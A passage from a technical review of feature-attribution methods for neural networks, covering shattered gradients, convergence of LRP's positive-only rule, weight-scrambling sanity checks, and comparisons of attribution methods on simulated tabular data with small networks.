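For small networks, it may be more useful to compare paths as well as final scores. When the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, the distribution of paths changed sharply even where the heatmaps kept some of their structure. In the max networks, for example, gradient × input gives $x_2$ a score of 0 in both cases, but that score is the sum −0.5 + 0.5 in the three-unit network and −1 + 1 in the two-unit network.

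## How depth and layer type affect each method

Attribution scores that work well in a two-layer network can fail in a sixteen-layer one. As depth increases, derivatives vary more erratically between inputs, and the positive-only rule tends to give every class the same scores. The second problem appears after fewer dense layers than convolutional layers.

### Shattered gradients

In a ReLU network, the derivative changes only where a unit switches on or off. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, examined these changes in untrained networks with a single input and 200 units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, because each switch added or removed only one unit's weight. With 24 layers, the derivatives at neighbouring inputs looked unrelated,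 like white noise, and they called such gradients "shattered".

Their explanation rests on counting paths. The derivative is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output, and a path counts only if every unit on it is on. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the derivatives at two inputs resemble each other only as far as the inputs share active paths. For two typical inputs, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each switches on half the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units are on for both. Half the units that are on for the first input are therefore also on for the second. With $L$ layers of ReLU units, this gives

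$$\text{correlation}=\left(\frac{1/4}{1/2}\right)^L=\frac{1}{2^L}$$

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to $(3/4)^L$. The decline should also be slower for similar inputs than for typical pairs, because similar inputs share more active units. If they share 90% of their active units in every layer, the same counting argument gives $0.9^L$.

| ReLU layers | Typical inputs | Typical inputs, skip connections | Similar inputs (90% shared) |
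|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

Very deep networks usually combine skip connections with batch normalization and multiply each layer's addition by a small factor. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a network with 100 layers and a factor of 0.1, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7.

A sensitivity map is exact for its own input at any depth, but in a deep network with shattered gradients it may describe only a tiny neighbourhood of that input, and a barely visible change to an image can rearrange the whole map. This is much less of a problem in a network with one hidden layer. The largest networks that count as small have six layers of weights, and so five layers of ReLU units. Judging by the table, their maps should still be fairly similar for similar inputs. Width matters less than depth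 here. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding layers can multiply the linear regions exponentially, while widening the layers adds them only at a polynomial rate.

The theorem covers dense networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same trend in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At a depth of two layers, the gradients for different images had a visible common structure. This structure faded quickly with depth unless the network had skip connections. They expect shattering to decrease during training, but their theory does not show by how much. Training does not always remove it, since the gradient-based scores for the moving "2" in Montavon and colleagues' experiment changed sharply in a trained network. A user can check a particular network by adding a little noise to an input and recomputing the derivatives.

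### When every class gets the same scores

For a given input, the positive-only rule turns each layer into a table of shares. Suppose two upper units pass relevance to two lower units as follows, with one column for each upper unit:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The first upper unit passes 90% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 10% to the second. The other upper unit passes on 20% and 80%. Suppose also that every layer has these shares, and that class 1 starts with all its relevance in the first top unit and class 2 with all of it in the second. The scores for the two classes are then the columns of $A^L$:

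| Layers | Scores for class 1 | Scores for class 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.70 |
| 6 | (0.71, 0.29) | (0.59, 0.41) | 0.12 |
| 16 | (0.6678, 0.3322) | (0.6645, 0.3355) | 0.003 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two columns by 30%, so after $L$ layers it is $0.7^L$, and both columns approach (2/3, 1/3). After 16 layers, a user would get practically the same explanation for either class.

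Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix only mixes the existing columns, so each new column lies between the old ones and the widest angle between columns cannot grow. In the limit, all the columns are multiples of one another, so the product has rank one. The inputs then receive relevance in the same proportions regardless of what enters at the top, and the upper layers can change only the overall size or sign of the scores. The proof assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are orthogonal.

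Because the convergence theorem assumes infinitely many layers, Sixt and colleagues measured how quickly convergence happens in finite networks. They replaced the relevance at the top of a network with random numbers, propagated it backward with each method, and repeated this with other random numbers. If the results point in the same direction (a cosine similarity of 1), the starting relevance no longer matters. They used 200 images on each of three networks: VGG-16, the much deeper ResNet-50, and a network with four convolutional and two dense layers that classified CIFAR-10 images.

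Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. In the two-unit example, the angle after six layers is still 12 degrees. Real layers mix many more units, which helps explain the difference. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, seven multiplications were enough to make the columns identical to within rounding error.

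In the convolutional layers of the six-layer network, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each location of the feature map. A high value means that the proportions of relevance within a location no longer depend on the starting relevance. The division of relevance between locations, which a heatmap shows, could still differ from class to class.

The evidence on whole heatmaps is clearest for VGG-16. For one photograph, the positive-only heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues also compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, using an image similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

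In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden units' scores are divided among the inputs in a single step, so repeated mixing cannot make the scores for different classes converge. The classes' scores can still be similar if the hidden units all draw on the same inputs. Comparing them with the scores for a second class, which takes one more backward pass, shows whether this is so for that prediction. A network that predicts a single quantity has no second class to compare, but its positive-only scores may still depend too little on the later layers.

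### Dense layers, convolutions and negative shares

In a dense layer, every upper unit can pass relevance to every lower unit, so the columns of the share matrix overlap and convergence is fast. In a convolutional layer, two units connected to distant patches pass relevance to separate sets of lower units, so their columns don't overlap, which is the case the theorem excludes. If each filter covers only one location, the scores converge within each location but not across the image. Larger filters overlap, so convergence gradually spreads across the image. In ResNet-50 it spreads quickly through the last block of layers, because the feature maps there are only 7 × 7 and a few 3 × 3 filters span them.

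This difference matters for the composite rule, which uses the basic rule in the dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the upper layers affected composite heatmaps only by making whole regions stronger or weaker, without changing the fine detail within them. On ResNet-50, the composite rule did not prevent convergence across the whole image, partly because global average pooling sends identical gradients to every location.

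In a small network with two 3 × 3 convolutions and a dense layer, each location in the last convolutional maps depends on a patch of only 5 × 5 pixels. The dense layer can still assign different amounts of relevance to different patches, so the composite rule should lose mostly detail within each patch. That is a much smaller loss than in VGG-16, where each location in the last maps depends on a large part of the photograph.

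Negative shares can prevent convergence. If the columns of a two-unit matrix are $(a,\,1-a)$ and $(b,\,1-b)$, the difference between the classes after $L$ identical layers is $(a-b)^L$. With non-negative shares, $a-b$ lies between −1 and 1, so the difference usually shrinks. But with columns of (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), $a-b$ is 2, and the difference grows to 64 after six layers. The classes stay distinct, but the scores can become very large.

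The basic rule keeps negative shares and did not converge in any of the three networks, as expected, since it is equal to gradient × input. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also has negative shares, but it converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisier.

DeepLIFT propagates positive and negative contributions backward separately, and negative weights transfer relevance between the two. To test whether this exchange matters, Sixt and colleagues removed it and found that the altered method converged, unlike the original.

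Other researchers had tried to make the heatmaps for different classes less alike by subtracting the heatmap for the other classes. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not prevent the convergence. A related fix for excitation backpropagation introduces negative weights in the final dense layer only. This makes the heatmaps more specific to a class, but they would become alike again in a network with more dense layers. A small convolutional network with one dense layer would avoid that particular difficulty.

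The fault may do little harm in some uses. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where simple local features predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence. They also suggest that few people had noticed the problem because the standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, so users rarely ask for the explanation of a second class.

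### Scrambling the weights

Weight-scrambling tests check for the same kind of fault directly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step, they recomputed the heatmaps for the same images and compared them with the originals. In a second version, they scrambled only one layer at a time and left the others intact.

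"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether heatmaps change when a network's weights are scrambled. It used Inception V3 and much simpler networks, one dense and one convolutional, that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM passed. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative derivatives to zero at each ReLU, hardly changed on any network. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that exaggerated this result for the early layers. In their own tests on VGG-16, the guided heatmaps still did not change when they scrambled the last layer. The positive-only rule and several related methods also failed, even after the scrambling had reached the convolutional layers.

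With signs removed, the scores from gradient × input and integrated gradients still resembled the originals after scrambling, and the outline of the object remained visible. But the rank correlation between the signed scores and the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the input, which appears as a factor in both sets of scores. The effect is largest for images that are mostly black. For example, a 100-pixel image of a digit might have 80 black pixels, which always score zero. Even if scrambling makes the sizes and signs of the other 20 scores completely random, the rank correlation between the old and new absolute scores is about 0.98, because the same 80 pixels rank last both times. The correlation between the signed scores is about zero. A heatmap that traces a digit clearly may therefore show only which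 pixels are not black. Standardised tabular data has few exact zeros, so this inflation should be much smaller there.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so there is no real pattern for an explanation to reveal. Its derivatives differed substantially from those of a properly trained network. In gradient × input and integrated gradients, the signs changed but the shape of the digit was still clear, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the result for a legitimate explanation.

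These tests suit small networks because retraining one takes little time. A user can compare the methods fairly by keeping the signs, explaining the same logit each time and leaving out inputs that are always zero.

### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that weight scrambling is a poor way to rank methods. Several of them helped develop LRP, which often does badly in this test, but their objections can be checked independently.

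They first point out that noise scores well on the test. The usual measure of image similarity depends on the covariance between two heatmaps, which is zero on average for independent noise. A program that ignored the network and printed random numbers would therefore score almost perfectly. Shattered gradients resemble noise, so derivatives may do well in deep networks partly because they are erratic.

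Binder and colleagues also object to scrambling from the top down, because the lower layers keep their trained weights and some resemblance between the heatmaps is therefore legitimate. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it either, and a correct explanation should score the grass near zero both before and after the scrambling. Units with large activations will also tend to remain important. If two groups contain the same number of units, and every activation in the first is at least ten times as large as any in the second, their theorem gives a bound. When random weights give the first group a positive total contribution, the chance that the second contributes more is about 3% or less.

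Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still strongly correlated, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. An explanation that changed completely would have misrepresented the network. Few small networks have skip connections, but the argument about lower layers applies to small networks too. In a network with one hidden layer, scrambling only the output weights doesn't change how the hidden units respond to the inputs.

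The rankings also conflicted with the results of a blurring test. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions better than derivatives, gradient × input or integrated gradients did. They acknowledge that blurring has its own problems because it produces unusual images. They conclude that weight scrambling can serve as a pass-or-fail check but cannot show which of two passing methods is better.

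This reply weakens the case against methods whose heatmaps change only partly, but it does not answer the objection to the positive-only rule in deep networks. Sixt and colleagues obtained nearly identical heatmaps for different classes with the trained weights, and their comparison involved no scrambling or shattered gradients.

### Later versions of the test

One repair scrambles all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula, in which $C$ is the complexity of the scores:

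$$\frac{C(\text{scrambled network})-C(\text{trained network})}{C(\text{trained network})}$$

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the result is 0.25. According to *REPEAT* (2024), a high positive value is desirable and a negative one is a bad sign. This version takes less computing than scrambling the network layer by layer. It also gives noise no advantage, since a method that returns equally complex noise for both networks gets about zero. No trained layers remain to keep the heatmaps alike. But the formula compares only overall complexity, so a method could pass by giving simple, wrong scores for the trained network.

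*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, still compares heatmaps but adds noise to the weights instead of replacing them. It uses this test on networks that assign temperature maps to decades, and also compares the explanation for the predicted decade with the explanation for a random one. The second comparison doesn't require changing the network's weights, so it avoids most of Binder and colleagues' objections.

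The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a complementary check, in which the researcher alters the network without altering its behaviour, so any change in the scores is unwanted. In the pump network, for example, someone could add 10 to every temperature reading and adjust the biases of the hidden units to compensate. The logit stays at 8 and the derivative for temperature stays at 2, but gradient × input for temperature rises from 6 to 26. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the baseline. Adding 10 shifts the zero point of the temperature scale, so contributions measured from zero have to change too. If the user also moves the baseline by 10, the scores stay the same.

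*Playing the Network Backward* uses the probabilities of the routes in its two-player games to compare networks' backward calculations instead of their heatmaps. For two networks with route probabilities $p$ and $q$, the Hellinger distance is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\text{routes}}\sqrt{p\,q}}$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no routes. If a network sends 80% of its relevance along one route and 20% along another, and scrambling swaps these percentages, the distance is about 0.45. Computing the distance takes only one backward pass.

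On VGG-16, ResNet-50 and an image transformer, the distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomized and levelled off near the value for completely random networks. On VGG-16, the stabilized basic rule's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the original scores after the whole network was randomized. The distance and the rank correlation were also nearly unrelated from image to image, so a similar heatmap did not imply a similar calculation.

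An unchanged heatmap is still a problem when the distance is large, because the heatmap is what the user reads. A large distance is also weak evidence that two networks behave differently. If the pump network's two hidden units swap positions, along with all their weights, the predictions and scores stay the same. But under the positive-only rule, every route now passes through the other position, so the distance is 1. Two training runs of a small network will usually place similar units in different positions, so a user would have to match up the units before comparing the runs.

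### Choosing layers and rules

Montavon and colleagues recommend convolutional ReLU networks with few dense layers for LRP. They observed that LRP spreads relevance over too many lower units in dense layers, which makes it less selective. Sixt and colleagues' later proof supports this advice for the positive-only rule, since overlapping shares also make the scores converge. Where dense layers are necessary, Montavon and colleagues suggest training them with dropout, which switches off random units.

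They also prefer average or sum pooling to max pooling and advise keeping biases at or below zero. Both choices fit the assumptions of deep Taylor decomposition, which Sixt and Landgraf have since disputed. Negative biases also help in practice by keeping more units inactive, which leaves fewer paths for relevance to follow.

Much of this advice is hard to follow in a small network. A network for tabular data usually has only dense layers, because neighbouring columns have no spatial relationship for a filter to use. Such a network can still have just one or two hidden layers, and its user can choose the basic rule, which does not converge. In a small image network, replacing max pooling with average pooling is a modest change, but it may reduce accuracy. Accepting a worse network to suit one explanation rule makes little sense when gradient × input or HiResCAM works with the original.

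The best values of α and β may also depend on depth. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, which has eight layers of weights. On GoogLeNet, which has 22, the positive-only rule (α = 1 and β = 0) was more stable. For networks in general, they suggest changing from the positive-only rule to α = 2 and β = 1 if the heatmaps are too diffuse or the user needs negative scores. The two networks differ in more than depth, so the comparison only suggests that depth matters, but a later mathematical result supports the same conclusion.

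### Averaging over many copies

Users often reduce noise by averaging the scores for many slightly altered copies of an input. Montavon and colleagues do this with images shifted by a few pixels, moving each heatmap back into place before averaging. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how quickly such averages settle when the alterations are random noise or changes of colour. The speed depends on how widely the scores can range. Starting from a total relevance of 1, they derived this limit on the range for an αβ rule with α = 1 + β in a network with $n$ layers:

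$$\text{range}\le\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\beta=0\\ 2^{\,n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \text{if }\beta>0\end{cases}$$

| Layers | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 3,072 |
| 8 | 1 | 49,152 |
| 22 | 1 | about 13 trillion |

The last two rows correspond to the depths of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. Actual scores are usually far smaller than these worst cases, which show how negative shares can build up with depth.

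The limit also guarantees that, under the positive-only rule, 185 copies are enough at any depth to bring the average for one input within 0.1 of its long-run value with 95% probability. With α = 2 and β = 1, the same guarantee requires about 26,600 copies for two layers and 1.7 billion for six. In practice, people use tens of copies.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan measured how far apart two independent averages were, using 25 to 100 copies of each of 1,000 photographs on three large networks. After they rescaled the scores to make the methods comparable, the distance for squared derivatives was 2.1 to 5.1 times as large as for the positive-only rule, but only 0.9 to 2.2 times as large as for the rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Without rescaling, the ratios ran into the hundreds and thousands, mainly because the methods produce scores of very different sizes.

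The limits on scores from the αβ rules do not depend on the size of the weights, but the corresponding limit on derivatives does. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan see this as the reason LRP responds so little to weight scrambling. Rank-one convergence explains the positive-only rule's behaviour more directly, because the pattern of scores can change even when their range is limited. The same convergence may also help the rule's averages settle quickly, since scores that depend little on the upper layers should vary less. With a small network, a thousand copies take little time, so a user can average derivatives or gradient × input until they settle instead of choosing a rule for its speed.

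## Experiments on tabular data with one hidden layer

Tests on simulated tabular data have produced nearly opposite rankings of sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation, mainly because some tests measured how well a method identified the inputs that mattered and others measured how well it estimated each input's contribution. Such data should still be an easy case for both methods when the network has one hidden layer, because this largely avoids the problems of depth. The gradients barely shatter, and relevance passes through only one layer of hidden units.

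### Dividing up the weights

Researchers were explaining networks of this size more than twenty years before LRP appeared. In 1991 G. D. Garson proposed dividing each hidden unit's outgoing weight among the inputs according to the size of their incoming weights. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output, input $i$ receives

$$G_i=\sum_j\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k|w_{kj}|}\,|v_j|$$

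The user then converts the results to percentages, as in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a chemistry paper. The method is an early kind of decomposition and resembles the $w^2$ rule, but it divides up the network's weights instead of a prediction. The formula doesn't use input values, so the scores are the same for every case.

Kingston, Maier and Lambert (2003), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, explain the main weakness. An input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another, and these effects should partly cancel. Garson's absolute values add them together. Olden and Jackson's alternative from 2002, the connection weight method, keeps the signs:

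$$C_i=\sum_j w_{ij}v_j$$

In the pump network, temperature has weights of 1 and −1 into the two hidden units, vibration has weights of 2 and 1, and the outgoing weights are 2 and −3. The connection weight is 2 + 3 = 5 for temperature and 4 − 3 = 1 for vibration. These are the derivatives the network would have if both hidden units were on, so the method belongs with sensitivity analysis. At the actual readings, the second unit is off, and the derivatives are 2 for temperature and 4 for vibration, so vibration ranks first. Connection weights are exact if the hidden units are linear, and *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (2020) uses this case to relate them to ordinary regression coefficients.

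Published versions of Garson's formula also differ. In Kingston and colleagues' version the outgoing weights cancel, so a hidden unit with almost no effect on the output counts as much as any other. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* (2025) prints the outgoing weights without absolute values. For the pump, this reverses the ranking:

| Method | Temperature | Vibration |
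|---|---|---|
| Garson, absolute outgoing weights | 43% | 57% |
| Garson, outgoing weights cancel | 42% | 58% |
| Garson, signed outgoing weights | 83% | 17% |
| Connection weights | 5 | 1 |
| Derivatives at the actual readings | 2 | 4 |

Garson's method is still in use, for example in *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* (2026). Its percentages mean little unless the reader knows which formula produced them.

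### Early comparisons in ecology and hydrology

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003), in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, applied seven methods to a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. They found partial derivatives the most useful because they gave the most complete results. A method that varies one input while holding the others fixed came second. Dividing up the weights and perturbing the inputs both ranked the inputs well but were unstable. Adding or removing inputs one at a time and recording the change in error gave the poorest results.

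Nobody knew how much each habitat feature mattered, so this ranking could not show which method was correct. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) made that objection in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* and repeated the comparison on simulated data with known relationships. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked every input correctly. Garson's method, the most common choice in ecology, did worst.

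A method that ignores activation functions should do best when the network is nearly linear, and a test by Kingston and colleagues shows how much this matters. They simulated a series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

$$x_t=0.3\,x_{t-1}-0.6\,x_{t-4}-0.5\,x_{t-9}+\text{noise}$$

The network started with 15 earlier values as inputs and five hidden units. To decide which inputs to keep, the researchers shuffled the targets, retrained the network many times and compared the resulting connection weights with those learned from the unshuffled targets. An input stayed only if its weight exceeded 95% of those from the shuffled data. After several rounds, only the three correct inputs and no hidden units remained. One training algorithm gave weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true values. But without hidden units, these weights are just the coefficients of a linear model.

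An earlier network in the same process still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. It predicted equally well (its error was 0.542, compared with 0.544 for the later network), but its largest connection weights, 3.50 and 3.53, belonged to two inputs that were not in the formula. Kingston and colleagues concluded that it had learned the wrong relationship. However, the two networks made almost the same predictions, which would be surprising if one of them depended so heavily on irrelevant inputs. The connection weights may have exaggerated that dependence because they leave out the slopes of the activation functions. Derivatives include those slopes, and software such as the R package *NeuralSens* (2020) can compute them.

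### Sensitivity analysis against the positive-only rule

Harris and Grzes tested sensitivity analysis and LRP on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. They wanted to know whether neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, rely on the same features. For the forests, they counted how often each feature appeared on the paths a case followed through the trees. One variant counted only the trees that voted with the majority.

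They simulated four problems in which every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1:

- *No important feature.* The class was random.
- *One important feature.* The class was 0 if $x_1$ exceeded 0.5 and 1 otherwise.
- *Two important features.* The class was 0 if $x_1+x_2$ was at most 1 or more than 1.5, and 1 otherwise.
- *Graded importance.* Each feature's influence on the class grew with its position in the table.

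Each problem came in three sizes: 300 cases with 6 features, 3,000 with 12, and 1,500 with 30. The networks had 4, 9 and 25 hidden units respectively. The researchers flipped the class labels with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. To explain each of 100 sampled cases, they trained a separate model on all the other cases, then averaged the feature ranks.

When no feature mattered, both neural network methods gave fairly even ranks at the two smaller table widths, while the forests wrongly ranked some features above others, because a decision tree has to split on some feature even when none is informative. This helped the forests when one feature decided the class. Sensitivity analysis also found that feature, perfectly in the 30-feature tables and almost perfectly in the others, but LRP did poorly at every size. With two important features, every method ranked them highest, though LRP only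 narrowly. On the graded problem, the forests recovered the order well. LRP recovered it only partly, and only when there was little noise and many cases per feature. Otherwise its ranks were nearly even.

The printed rule for the graded problem cannot be quite right. It assigns class 1 when $\sum_i (i/n)\,x_i$ exceeds 0.5, where $n$ is the number of features. With six features, this sum averages 1.75 and falls below 0.5 in only about one case in 800. The class would therefore be almost constant apart from noise, and no method could have recovered the order. Harris and Grzes probably divided the sum by the total weight, which would make the classes about equally common.

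On the real datasets there was no known answer, so they compared the methods with one another:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Random forest accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 85.1% | 91.4% | Most methods except LRP shared two top features |
| Abalone | 56.0% | 54.8% | Broad agreement; sensitivity analysis and the forests had the same top feature |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 72.6% | 68.1% | LRP missed two of the three features the other methods favoured |
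| White wine | 58.8% | 70.9% | All found the two features experts had named, LRP less clearly |
| Phishing websites | 87.2% | 89.2% | LRP agreed strongly with the forests |

An explanation can agree with a forest and still be wrong, because the forest is a different model and may use different features. But sensitivity analysis and LRP explained the same networks, so their differences on the retinopathy data must come from the methods. On the glaucoma data, the feature rankings from the neural networks and forests agreed poorly over all 66 features but much better over the top five, which suggests that the correlation was lower because unimportant features were ranked almost at random.

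Harris and Grzes then tried to improve LRP's results on the graded problem, using 10 features, 8 to 24 hidden units and between 2,500 and 250,000 cases. More units and more data both helped, and the correct order became clear with the largest network and dataset, although the ranks still differed little. They took this as a hint that deeper networks might suit LRP better, but these experiments had widened the networks without adding layers.

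### What a network without biases has to learn

A calculation that is not in Harris and Grzes's paper suggests a different cause. They used only the positive-only rule of LRP, in networks without biases. In such a network, doubling every input doubles every logit and leaves the predicted class unchanged. A case with $x_1=0.3$ and all other features at 0.4 belongs to class 1. The doubled case, with values of 0.6 and 0.8, belongs to class 0, but the network must predict the same class for both.

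The network therefore cannot learn to check whether $x_1$ exceeds 0.5. It can only compare $x_1$ with the other inputs. With six features, the five irrelevant ones average 0.5 over the dataset, so their mean can replace the missing threshold. The hidden units for the two classes could be

$$h_{\text{class 1}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(0.2(x_2+\dots+x_6)-x_1\bigr)$$

$$h_{\text{class 0}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_1-0.2(x_2+\dots+x_6)\bigr)$$

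with each unit's value serving as the logit for its class. This network classifies about 90% of noise-free cases correctly. With 12 or 30 features, the mean of the irrelevant ones varies less, and the figure rises to about 93% or 96%.

Suppose the five irrelevant features are all 0.5. If $x_1$ is 0.2, the network predicts class 1 with a logit of 0.3. If $x_1$ is 0.8, it predicts class 0, also with a logit of 0.3. The scores for the predicted class are:

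| Method | $x_1=0.2$: score of $x_1$ | Each other feature | $x_1=0.8$: score of $x_1$ | Each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared derivatives | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Gradient × input, basic rule | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Positive-only rule | 0 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0 |

The positive-only rule ranks the decisive feature last for one class and first for the other. The classes are equally common, so the feature's average rank is in the middle, much as Harris and Grzes found. Squared derivatives always rank it first. The choice of rule could therefore explain the failure even if the lack of depth did no harm.

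Adding a bias alone would not fix this. The unit for class 1 could then be $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x_1)$, but $x_1$ would still have only a negative contribution, so the positive-only rule would still give it a score of zero. The rule can't count a low value as evidence when the inputs range from 0 to 1. Gradient × input does better, but at $x_1=0.05$ it gives $x_1$ a score of −0.05 and the others 0.1 each, so the decisive feature has the smallest score even in absolute value.

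Using the average case as the baseline solves the problem here. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's distance from 0.5 gives $x_1$ a score of 0.3 and the other features 0, for both classes. Standardising the columns before training would move the zero point in the same way.

Harris and Grzes do not report their trained weights, so this remains a hypothesis. Repeating the experiment with the basic rule and standardised inputs would test it. Adding dense layers is unlikely to help the positive-only rule, since its scores for different classes become more alike as the network gets deeper.

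Harris and Grzes also suspect that LRP suits raw inputs such as pixels, partly because it produces a clear picture of a handwritten digit. The background of that picture stays blank whatever the network has learned, because black pixels always score zero under the positive-only rule. Sensitivity analysis doesn't multiply by the input, so it can give background pixels high scores. Zero is a natural baseline for ink on a black image, but in a table scaled from 0 to 1 it is only the lowest value in the column.

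### Why methods disagree on simulated tables

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested both whether methods find the right inputs and whether they measure contributions correctly. Their ReLU networks had three hidden layers, so they were deeper than those of Harris and Grzes but still small. One of their examples simulates an outcome from four variables:

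$$Y=X_1+X_2+X_3^2+X_4+\text{noise}$$

The derivatives for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ stayed close to 1 in every case. These values are correct, but they don't show how much a particular value of $X_2$ added to a prediction. Gradient × input shows this relative to zero. Since $X_2$ averages 2, its typical contribution is 2 when measured from zero and 0 when measured from its mean.

In Koenen and Wright's main simulations, the outcome was the sum of separate effects from 12 independent variables. They trained 200 networks for each setting. For each variable, they correlated its attribution scores over 1,000 test cases with its true contributions. Correlation ignores constant shifts and differences of scale, so methods with different baselines can still perform equally well.

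Another simulation had 20 variables, of which only ten affected the outcome. Here they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked variables in each case were relevant. The results differed sharply:

| Method | Measuring each variable's contribution | Separating relevant from irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Poor, sometimes with negative correlations | Nearly perfect for linear and categorical effects, good for non-linear ones |
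| Gradient × input, basic rule | Good for linear effects, weaker for non-linear ones | Weaker, especially for non-linear effects |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, mean baseline | Good throughout | Noticeably weaker than the Shapley-based methods |
| Shapley-based methods | Good throughout, best for weak effects | The most reliable overall |

Even perfect derivatives would fail to measure contributions in this way. If a variable's effect is linear, its derivative is the same in every case, so it cannot correlate with the variable's contributions. Derivatives have an advantage in separating relevant variables from irrelevant ones, because an irrelevant variable's derivative is near zero everywhere, while even a relevant variable's contribution falls to zero when its value is close to the baseline. Harris and Grzes's one-feature problem tested this ability, so their good result for sensitivity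 analysis does not show that it measures contributions well.

A large derivative with respect to an input does not show that a network's accuracy depends on that input. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) applies several explanation methods to a regression network and notes that the features with high local sensitivity often differ from those most relevant to the network's overall performance.

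The αβ rule did moderately well on linear effects but was close to guessing on non-linear ones. The basic rule did better on the same networks. This supports the view that Harris and Grzes's choice of rule caused much of LRP's failure, since the positive-only rule is the extreme member of the αβ family. It also suggests that lack of depth was not the main cause, because the αβ rule did poorly on non-linear effects even with three hidden layers.

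Data preparation also affected the results. Methods with a zero baseline performed worse when Koenen and Wright left continuous variables unscaled or divided them by their largest absolute value. Standardising the variables, or using their means as the baseline, largely corrected this. For categorical variables, giving each level its own column worked better than numbering the levels, which imposes an arbitrary order. With binary variables coded 0 and 1, gradient × input always gives the value 0 a score of zero. When such variables had weak effects, its scores correlated negatively with the truth.

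These results have two limitations. The simulated variables were uncorrelated and did not interact, unlike those in most real tables. The networks also learned some effects incompletely. For effects with abrupt jumps, they explained about 60% of the variation in the outcome, compared with about 20% for a linear model. Some of the unexplained variation was noise, but an attribution method could also score lower for correctly describing a network's mistakes.

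Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between contribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. They argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same quantity, so a mismatch between plain derivatives and estimated Shapley values is unsurprising. They advise users to check that both methods explain the same output and group the features the same way, since one method might score a categorical feature as a whole while another scores each of its columns.

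### Tests from 2025 and 2026

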